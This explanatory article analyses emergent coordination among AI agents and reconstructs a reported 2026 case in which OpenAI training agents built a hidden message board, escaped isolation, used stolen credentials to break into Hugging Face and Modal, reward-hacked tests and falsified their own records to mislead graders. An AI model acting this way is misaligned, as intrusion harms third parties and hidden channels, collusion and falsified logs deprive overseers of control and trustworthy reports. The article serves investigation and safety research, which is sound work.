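# Emergent coordination and collective goals in networks of AI agents

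## What coordination means, and what would make a goal collective

Emergent coordination in a network of AI agents is a pattern in which the agents' actions come to depend on one another in an organised way that no designer or operator arranged. It became a pressing practical concern in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart built themselves a message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anyone investigating such a case has to determine whether the agents influenced one another at all. Whether the group pursued a goal that its members did not pursue individually is a separate question, and much harder to answer.

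### Agents, copies and channels

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. It can repeat this loop for hours or days, searching the web and writing and running programs. The report uses "plan" and similar words for patterns of behaviour, without suggesting human-like understanding or intent, and "goal" should be read the same way.

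Many copies of one model can run at once as separate agents. Each copy has its own task and its own context (the text it has read and written so far), and does not automatically see the other copies' contexts. Developers run copies in parallel to test a model on thousands of problems at once, for example. But the copies share the model's habits and blind spots. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can therefore appear across a whole population of agents, which has no real parallel in a workforce of people who think for themselves.

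Many current agents write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. If the developer keeps this text, investigators can read it alongside the agent's actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that overseers can search it for intent to misbehave, though the method is imperfect and may be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Written reasoning is good evidence when it fits what the agent then did, but weak evidence on its own.

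Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat. It even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems, and it set off a security alert. If a thousand copies of the model faced the same impossible test, each would have the same reason to look for a way around it at about the same time, and an observer could easily mistake the result for a conspiracy.

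For agents to influence one another, they need a shared channel, which can be anything that one agent can write to and another can read, such as a common folder, even if nobody meant it for messages. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) cites a test in which copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. A channel can also carry much less information. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. They could not see one another's guesses and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. Because every guess changed the total, each agent could affect the feedback the others received. The game also shows why acting alike is a poor sign of coordination. If all the agents correct their guesses in the same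 way, the total swings back and forth around the target, and the group succeeds only when members do different things that fit together.

### Coordination by design, and the other kind

Much coordination among agents is deliberate. In commercial coding tools, an agent called an orchestrator splits a job into parts and starts subagents to work on them in parallel. If twenty subagents fetch the same file because the orchestrator told them to, their coordination isn't emergent. An investigator should check for such an instruction before considering more unusual explanations.

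A group's coordination can be partly designed and partly emergent. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They also gave the agents a forum on which to coordinate and told them to review one another's findings. The agents then divided the labour in a way the researchers had not arranged, building their own tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. It therefore makes sense to ask who arranged each feature of a group's behaviour, rather than apply one label to the whole.

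Training further blurs the line between designed and emergent coordination. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents played an important part in making the agents in the July case defer to one another. A habit that developers instilled on purpose can appear in a setting where they wanted no cooperation. The coordination there is still emergent, even though training contributed to it.

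### Five accounts of the same twenty requests

Suppose a firm starts twenty agents, all copies of one model, at nine in the morning. Each has a different program to repair and works in its own sealed workspace. An operator's mistake has made it impossible to pass the tests used to judge the repairs. The agents cannot message one another, but they all fetch software from the same store, where they can also leave files. Between ten and eleven, the store's log shows that all twenty requested the same file, a list of test settings.

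The weakest account is parallel behaviour, in which the agents acted alike because they have the same model, task or surroundings, and did not influence one another. Each ran its test, got an error message that named the settings file, and went to fetch that file. Parallel behaviour can also explain the timing, because copies that start together and work at the same pace get stuck at the same time.

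Agents can make matching choices simply because they are alike. When Anthropic started a group of agents at the same moment on a joint programming project, 18 of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction-writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, measured something similar in simulated robots that sometimes wanted the same destination. Each robot used its own copy of a model to decide which robot should have it, without negotiating. For five of the seven models tested, the copies gave matching answers at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. The best model's copies matched in 99.0% and the weakest's in 60.6%. However, the robots had exchanged their rankings of the destinations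 once, and the prompts told each copy that the others were identical models. Each copy therefore chose with the others in mind, which makes this a borderline case between likeness alone and the next account. Still, matching choices clearly do not prove that the agents exchanged messages about them.

A convention is a shared way of acting that each agent follows because others do. Suppose the store holds three identical copies of the settings file under different names, and shows how often agents have downloaded each. An early agent takes the second copy by chance, and later ones see the count and take it too. If the first agent had picked the third copy, all twenty might have ended up using that one. This sensitivity to accident separates a convention from a shared habit. Both can occur in the same case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July case for the evaluation organisation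 METR and the safety group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They believe that two agents on the message board independently thought of having a personal mailbox. Another agent then inspected an existing mailbox and copied the idea, noting in its reasoning that it was adopting a new convention.

Cooperation for individual ends differs from a convention in that agents help one another, each because it expects to do better at its own task. Suppose an agent that finds a useful setting now adds it to the settings file, and all twenty agents keep fetching the file to see what the others have added. None of them needs to care about the group. Anthropic saw a commercial version of this in a pricing game, where three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a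 private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Because every seller gained, self-interest is enough to explain the agreement.

The fourth account is that members pursue a collective goal, an outcome for the group that they work towards even when doing so does not help their own tasks, or harms them. Suppose the agents are trying to find out whether the tests would accept an altered settings file. They can only find out by submitting a repair that relies on it, and submitting ends an agent's run. A few agents fetch the file, submit, and arrange for the result to reach the store, where the others can read it. The agents that submitted cannot use the result, and they may have lost their own chance to succeed. Wijk and colleagues call such a test a self-risking experiment. It differs from ordinary cooperation because the agent gives up something that its own task cannot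 recover. How much it gives up matters a great deal, since an agent that is already sure to fail loses little by volunteering.

The strongest claim is that the twenty agents form a group agent, meaning a group that itself holds goals and adjusts its actions to them while its members come and go. Suppose the firm replaces six of the agents halfway through the hour, and the new ones take up the open jobs. When the operator deletes the settings file, some agents look for a copy, others watch for its return, and the requests resume in a new place with the same purpose. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit the idea that a group may have representations and motives distinct from those of its members. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a more behavioural standard, under which a group is a collective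 agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. In the example, knowing the group's goal would have to make the next requests easier to predict than knowing only the agents' separate tasks.

That standard needs a further condition, because almost anything counts as an agent if its goal is trivial enough. A stone, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this description makes no false predictions but also no informative ones, and they require a non-trivial agent's behavior to differ between at least some circumstances.

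Their work also shows that the fifth account does not strictly contain the fourth, although the five run from the weakest claim to the strongest. One of their examples is a learning program made up of a critic, which only tries to predict rewards accurately, and an actor, which picks the actions the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself, yet the pair behaves as though it did. A group could likewise have a goal that none of its members works for, so an investigator who finds no self-sacrifice among the members has not ruled out a group agent.

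Real cases may well be mixtures. Twelve of the agents might have followed the error message and five followed the download count, while the other three were running an experiment for the others. A single agent can also change during its run. It might arrive because of the error message, stay to exchange settings with the others, and use the last of its budget on a test whose result it will never see.

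### What happens when someone intervenes

The log entry is the same under all five accounts, but the accounts differ in what the agents would do next if the operator changed something. For example, the operator could close the channel, so that the store still serves the file but hides the download counts and accepts no additions. The operator could also repair the impossible tests or stop one agent.

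| Account | Channel closed | Tests repaired | One agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel behaviour | No change | Requests cease | The other nineteen carry on |
| Convention | Running agents keep to the usual copy; new ones may choose another | Fewer requests, but any agent that still needs the file takes the usual copy | No change, even if that agent began it |
| Cooperation for individual ends | Helping stops, unless another channel is cheap to find | Helping stops, since each agent can pass alone | The others lose its contributions |
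| Collective goal of the members | Members spend their own effort on restoring contact | Some keep working for the others when they could simply pass | Others take over its work, if they know of it |
| Group agent | Contact returns in another form and agents divide the work afresh | The group keeps its goal, unless the repair achieves it | Another agent, perhaps a newcomer, fills the role |

These expectations may not always hold, and activity that continues after a channel is closed is weaker evidence of a collective goal than it seems. When Anthropic removed every direct channel from its pricing game, the agents kept matching prices to the penny because they could still read one another's prices on a public listings board. A lost channel can also return without any group having preserved it, because copies of one model with the same problem may independently invent the same solution. Wijk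 and colleagues found that the agent that started the main message board in July did not know that others had started one about five hours earlier.

Which remedy could work depends on which account is right. If the requests were parallel behaviour, repairing the tests would stop them and policing the store would be wasted effort. If members were working for a collective goal, some of them may continue after the repair. Anderson draws a related distinction about the July case, in which contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm may itself have been an agent less well aligned than its members. Training individual agents to resist bad examples would address the cause if the first is true, but might not be enough if the second is, because the fault could lie in how the members combine.

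### The order of work

If harm is under way, containing it comes before working out in what sense the agents are acting as a group. Stolen credentials are just as usable whether the agents are coordinating only loosely or pursuing a collective goal. But somebody should copy the logs, channel contents and transcripts before anyone wipes them, since closing a channel can destroy the best evidence of what passed through it.

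After that, it makes sense to work from the record towards the goal. The investigator first builds a timeline of which agents ran when, what each could read and what it did, and marks any gaps. The next step is to check for influence by finding out whether an agent saw another's trace before it acted or only afterwards. The investigator then measures coordination against a null model, a baseline for how much apparent coordination there would be if the agents did not influence one another. With copies of one model, that baseline can be very high, as the 18 identical branch names suggest.

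If coordination exceeds the baseline, it is worth asking about goals: which agent gave something up for the others, whether that agent still had anything to lose, and whether the aim outlasted the agents that began it. The verdict should then give the weakest explanation that covers the evidence for each part of the episode, and the observation that rules out anything weaker.

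## Reconstructing what the OpenAI agents did from May to July 2026

The timeline of the OpenAI case comes mainly from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers April to late July. Wijk and colleagues wrote the other report after six days at OpenAI's offices, and it deals almost entirely with 7 to 13 July. The two aren't fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the outside team's data and drew on its findings. OpenAI is the only source for nearly everything before 7 July and after 13 July.

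### From a stray file to an overloaded store

In May, OpenAI was training the agents by giving them practice tasks and rewarding good results. Many had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, a package storage product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI had given them all the same login for it.

On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time trying to reach the internet through the store and failed, but one of its attempts left a file there. On 12 May an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not get. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and wrote a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the store began to find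 notes like this one. They added their own requests, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents could use it through their shared login, without breaking in.

Accounts of how this began differ. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes a single model that got stuck on a cybersecurity test, found that it could write to the store, and left a note. It dates the discovery to within a day of 7 May. In OpenAI's report, one agent left a file by accident and a different agent wrote a note four days later, both during ordinary training tasks. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on the video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, also describes two agents, a few days apart. OpenAI's list of key events goes back further, to 20 April, when an agent first wrote an arbitrary file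 to the store.

Agents sometimes write files to test a system or to keep notes for themselves, so a file is not necessarily a message. The note of 12 May is the earliest one that OpenAI describes as meant for another agent to read, which makes 12 May the better date for the start of communication.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, which could read what earlier models had left on the board. Traffic from agents kept growing, and late on 4 July it brought the store down. OpenAI took the store offline, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message on the old board.

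The wipe deleted the old messages but not what the models had learned. The persistent model, which went on to drive the events of July, had trained while the first board was in use, so its agents may well have kept the habit of looking for a similar board.

### The second board and the attack

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The relevant test was the benchmark from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 898 flaws in real software. In each task, an agent must turn one flaw into a working attack on a test machine and prove its success by retrieving a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of the persistent model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with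 reduced safeguards.

By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, a few agents were exchanging messages in one part of the new store. At about 23:00, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for ideas in another part by putting it into the name of a folder. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible. Its post started what became the main message board.

OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01, seven hours before that request. The two times are probably compatible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the founder discovered that it could create folders and, about seven hours later, used one to ask for help, so OpenAI's log entry may well be one of the founder's early test folders.

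Three hours after the founder's request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Within hours they had also worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted it and received full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, in which Wang and colleagues describe a second AI that reads each transcript and rejects a flag obtained by the wrong route. They wrongly assumed that OpenAI used the same check, and much of their later work, including most of their interest in Hugging Face, was aimed at getting past it.

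On 9 July the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board whether anyone had a login. At about 09:40 the next day, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and posted them. The times in the two reports match almost to the minute, but OpenAI counts 14 credentials and Wijk and colleagues mention two. Agents spent the rest of that day trying to open accounts and requesting access to private datasets, mostly without success.

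The attack proper began at about 04:40 on 11 July, when 38148c first got private data out of Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing, and the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. At about 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 gained much deeper access and became one of the coordinators. Over the whole episode, agents broke into OpenAI's package store, a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Many also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to mislead the grader.

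At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that an AI-assisted ranking identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed these runs, because the agents had not discussed any approaching end to their budgets and two batches that had started at different times stopped together. But the investigators do not know what the process was and did not check how the individual transcripts end. OpenAI's report does not explain the stoppage either.

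For this reason, the sharp drop in messages on 12 July is little evidence of whether the agents would have given up by themselves. The harm did not drop with the messages. OpenAI lists several serious events after the mass exit, including the download of a 731 MB private file on the afternoon of 12 July and of private source code early on 13 July. Fewer agents remained, but they still had the access that the others had gained. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

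The board was still there after most of the agents that built it were gone. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run, copies of a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the store. They used it to regain administrator rights that the earlier group had held. Their activity that day finally set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own part in the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues also noticed later agents that had rediscovered the board and adopted its way of signing messages, though this fell outside the period they were investigating. They found 5,855 files on the board, of which 5,161 dated from 7 to 13 July. Since OpenAI had emptied the store on 6 July, the other files, nearly 700, must have come later.

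### How many agents took part

The published figures count different things, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched on ExploitGym from 7 July |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part on the main board between 8 and 13 July |
| Over 70,000 | Messages and files they sent there |
| About 1.2 million | Separate entries on the board, most of them fragments of files |
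| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 533 | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack; over 90% of them joined it |

The gap between 70,000 and 1.2 million exists because the board limited the length of each entry, so an agent had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to send it. Counting entries would therefore overstate the amount of conversation by a factor of about 17.

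The 90% figure covers only agents that were already regular users of the board, and it includes those that joined the attack briefly and moved on. Most agents in the test never took part on the board. It is unknown how many of those noticed it and stayed away, because the investigators' main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had dealt with the board. Without that comparison group, these transcripts can't show how strongly the board drew agents in.

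At the height of the attack, on the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face. Meanwhile, some agents were still working on other ways to mislead the grader, and a few had formed small teams with agents that had the same task.

### How the agents organised their work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a part of the name that OpenAI redacted) and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, so it posted a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer called the founder "my predecessor" in its reasoning and thanked it.

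The handover saved the successor from repeating work, such as an inspection of source code that the founder had recorded in its notes as done. But it also passed on errors. The founder told its successor that the flag method was useless because the grader was strict about how agents obtained a flag. That was the mistaken assumption from the ExploitGym paper, and the successor organised hundreds of agents around it.

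It did so mainly by handing out assignments. An agent would receive a message naming a piece of work, often with a request not to duplicate someone else's, and might then pass parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share started near 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Both figures are rough. The 10% compares counts from two different ways of recognising an assignment, and with a sample of 30, the true share of agents who received such work could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

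Even so, they show that the successor did not direct the whole group. It had far more than one agent's share of influence, but about nine in ten assignments came from others. It had little to do with starting the search for Hugging Face credentials, which began with the founder's question, and it was not a main coordinator of the attack. It appeared to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look for a link between Hugging Face and the tests found none, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

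Assigned work often went badly. From time to time an agent's workspace restarted and returned the agent to an earlier state, and many agents wanted to know why. They pooled reports and suggested that a lack of memory was to blame, but dropped the idea when others described restarts with plenty of memory free. The successor then assigned the question to one agent, which tried many approaches but made little progress, and two large waves of restarts caught the group unprepared. After that, one agent tried and failed to build an automatic log of restarts, and another took over and succeeded. Meanwhile, an agent had noticed the interval between two waves, wrongly predicted a third, and persuaded others to hurry their plans.

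Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes because the board had become crowded. By the evening of 9 July, listing just its top level produced 14 megabytes of text. Nobody ever used the first mailbox. The second appeared about five hours later and received its first message from another agent about five hours after that. When its owner tried to reply to a colleague in the same way, it found that the colleague had no mailbox. Other agents adopted the idea only after they could see a working example. One agent that copied it ended up with 124 entries in its mailbox, and by the end of 13 July the investigators could connect 19,504 messages with mailboxes.

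The group used a few terms for work on shared items. HOLD was a request to wait, VETO blocked a proposal, and an owner was the only agent allowed to change an item. In one case, a team had made agent B the sole owner of a file, which vanished while B was silent. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that a teammate had once waited for a set time before stepping in. D then announced its own countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed. B later returned, thanked D and agreed to leave the file alone.

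A veto could also restrain an agent. One agent that had found someone's email credentials considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and raised the idea on the board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the plan.

But these rules worked only when agents chose to follow them. One agent asked for vetoes on a high-stakes proposal, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another kept respecting a hold even though it saw many agents ignoring it. A third found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, so a job was about to run the wrong program. Agents could also treat the rules as a substitute for permission from the people in charge. When one agent found credentials for a cloud service, it noted that there were no HOLDs and that the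 board did not forbid using them, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

The last of these inventions, signing messages with a cryptographic key, came on 13 July. Anyone could post under any name on the board, and an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Within about half an hour, an agent published a key and began to sign its messages. A valid signature shows that a message comes from whoever published the key, but not that this agent has any right to give orders, or even that it is the agent that used the name before. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

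### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI describes the incident as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its own goal. It attributes the effect of those messages to a habit from training. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever answered correctly. These unsolved tasks made up 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of those discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Differences in running time may partly explain this, because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, whereas an agent that is stuck keeps exploring and has many more hours to find the board.

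The number of truly impossible tasks is less certain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable and that they don't have a known solution for every task. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* cites an email in which they estimated that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the benchmark's standard configuration. That leaves 30–40% impossible, or about 270 to 360 tasks, which is more than the 198 that no model has solved. These figures seem inconsistent at first, because they imply that models solved dozens of impossible tasks.

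The likely explanation is a difference in what counts as a solution. Wang and colleagues accept a flag only if the agent used the flaw it was given. In their tests, GPT-5.5 retrieved the flag in 210 tasks but used that flaw in only 120 of them, because it often found another way in. If OpenAI counted any correct flag, a task that is impossible by the intended route could still count as solved. An agent told to use only that route would still have been stuck.

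OpenAI found that the more reasoning agents were allowed to do, the more likely they were to use the board. It had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products offer, to measure the most the models could achieve. Because OpenAI set these budgets itself, they are better evidence of a cause than task difficulty is. But longer runs also give agents more chances to come across the board, so the comparison cannot show whether more reasoning made them readier to break rules.

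OpenAI's account of training is the hardest part to check. The company trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. When it searched the written reasoning from past training runs, it found rare cases of agents collaborating through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Typically, one agent had left a note in a shared system, as a memory aid or a test, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI believes that agents first did this because they carried over what they had practised with the tool, and that training then reinforced it. In one of the training runs behind the persistent model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

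Training rewarded other bad habits. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Similar cheating became more common over the runs that led to the incident, and agents also probed the surrounding systems more often when the expected tools did not work.

All this fits OpenAI's explanation but does not establish it, because OpenAI reports a rise over a single run but no comparison with a model that never practised with the tool. An OpenAI researcher gave Wijk and colleagues the same explanation, but testing it was outside their remit. Several researchers also told them that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards of various kinds since at least May. This suggests that the boards did not require a "rare combination" of circumstances, although the attack on Hugging Face may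 have.

### How the investigators rebuilt the record

On 20 July, OpenAI copied the relevant part of the store, which held about 20 million files and folders. The agents had begun the names of their messages with "zz", apparently because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order and this put messages at the top. Selecting names with this prefix left about 1.2 million entries. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the entries without this prefix and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

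The investigators also needed transcripts, which record a single agent's actions and written reasoning, to learn what an agent had read and why it acted. OpenAI first provided about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators checked how complete this set was by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could find the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and found the writer of a quarter of them.

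For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI selected transcripts more simply, by searching the runs of 7 to 13 July for the board's address in the store. This produced 1,196 transcripts and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and the agent, but not the action, behind another six. They could not identify the agent behind the remaining message. With a sample of 100, the share of all messages whose agent can't be identified could still be as high as about 5%, but this is a large improvement over the earlier set.

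Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project, when it was part of an agent's name. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the team learned of the successor and the broad structure of the projects only on that visit, and understood much of this only on its last day. Investigators who look only for signs of a break-in can easily miss the agents that were assigning the work.

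The transcripts recorded roughly when each run began and ended, but not the time of each action. The investigators estimated these times from nearby moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each. The typical error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, and the worst was about nine hours off. However, known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in stretches with few of them. If two agents had the same idea within a few minutes of each other in such a stretch, it is impossible to tell from the reconstructed times which agent had it first.

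### Gaps and doubtful evidence

The set includes almost all the writers, but some of what they did is missing. Restarts wiped parts of many transcripts, and others break off early. Wijk and colleagues believe they have a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents also used other channels, including other parts of the store and outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the store. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

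Some of the surviving evidence may be false. About 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of falsifying an agent's record. The tests that the investigators found were obvious, but they might have missed more skilful ones. The board may also have been altered, because agents gained extensive control over the store on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators saw earlier attempts to delete messages fail, and they think it unlikely that anyone altered the board much, but they had no transcripts from that last day.

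OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It withheld the size of the agents' budgets and details of the restarts, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many of the thoughts in the published account are paraphrases. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that the need to keep companies willing to invite outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

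The limited scope is a bigger problem for anyone studying causes. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the persistent model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt it gave the agents and the early messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat. Wijk and colleagues do say that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the flaw it had been given. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge whether anything in the prompt encouraged the agents to cooperate.

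One weakness of the investigation is that an AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the team did not notice for some time; one agent, for example, made up differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change under an innocent label, without making clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out, and they worried that reading about agents working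 together might encourage the model to side with those agents.

This affects some findings much more than others. The number of entries on the board and the wording of the messages can be checked against the store, and signatures can be checked against the 19 published keys. But the team relied on a model's reading of long, obscure text to determine the share of assignments that came from one agent, group messages into projects, and identify agents' reasons for joining the attack. The team checked what it could by hand. For the reasons for joining, it had an AI label 100 transcripts and did not have time to inspect the labels carefully.

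## Finding how the coordination arose

A timeline shows who wrote what and when, but not why other agents responded. Agents can come to act together without an organiser by finding something another agent left behind, matching their partners one at a time, siding with a visible majority, or copying conduct that seems to be allowed. Researchers have studied each of these, but they differ in whether they told agents to agree or rewarded them for agreeing. An agent that earns points for matching others has a reason to do so that agents in a real incident may lack.

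### Traces that become messages

An ant can follow a trail to food without meeting the ant that laid it. Biologists call this stigmergy, in which one animal's changes to its surroundings guide what the next animal does. Files can guide agents in the same way. For example, agents in OpenAI's training runs found notes that were not meant for them and inferred that other agents were present.

The fullest record of the process comes from DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers that OpenAI's agents used in May and June 2026. According to Willison, agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began leaving lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they discovered the agents' use of DseWiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. An OpenAI spokesperson said that it was unrelated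 to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used the wiki's full edit history to study how the agents organised themselves. Each agent had to find a number on a public statistics website, wait ten to ninety minutes, and then answer a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. Its sealed workspace allowed simple web requests, which were enough to edit the wiki. An agent that had reached the fourth question posted that question and its answer, so that an agent still on the second could prepare. Nobody asked the agents to cooperate, and the only obvious incentive was that shared answers could help an agent pass.

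Counts of the activity vary. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, and some of the messages were about getting around security restrictions. De Marzo and colleagues had 13,661 edits under 3,099 names after removing human accounts. They concentrated on the 1,201 names used to write on at least one page about a test question. The names they left out included 753 that appeared on a single day, when a swarm of agents spent the evening saving links to a government dataset.

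The wiki is unusually good evidence because an agent could find what others had written in only two places, the page it was editing and a list of the latest edits across the site. The wiki had no directory, and 88% of its pages had no links leading to them. The agents could have built an index but never did, so a group can share habits without being well organised.

New arrivals chose pages almost in proportion to their share of the list of the last 100 edits, so a page that made up a fifth of the list received about a fifth of the choices. The number of agents that had already written on a page mattered much less. Having a few authors roughly doubled a page's chances, but additional authors made no difference. But each edit put the page back at the top of the list, where more agents would see it. In a simulation where agents chose pages based only on recent edits, 2.8% of pages attracted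 at least 20 names, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki.

The agents copied one another's names in much the same way. They built usernames from pieces such as "Open", "Research" and "Scout", and 94% of the pieces had appeared in an earlier name. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too.

For wording, De Marzo and colleagues give a formula. Suppose that two forms, A and B, compete, and that a fraction ρ of the examples on a page use A. The probability that the next agent writes A is

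P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

Here μ_A is the probability that an agent writes A when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the probability that it writes B when the page shows only A. Their sum measures how far the agent follows its own habits. If μ_A is 5% and μ_B is 4%, an agent that sees A in 80% of the examples writes A with a probability of 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78%. The sum averaged 0.09 for terms that agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" for the fourth question, and 0.28 for typography, such as capital letters or commas in numbers.

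Two agents that both write "CONFIRMED" in capitals may just share a habit, since agents that saw only the lower-case form still used capitals 14% of the time. A coined term is much better evidence that one agent read another's work. But copies of one model can also coin the same odd phrase independently, as with Anthropic's 18 identical branch names. An investigator can check for this by giving fresh copies the same task without access to the channel and counting how often they coin the term.

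The wiki study explains less about why the agents shared answers at all. Each simulated agent makes as many edits as a real one did, so the models take the decision to join in as given. The edit history also shows what an agent could have read but not what it actually read.

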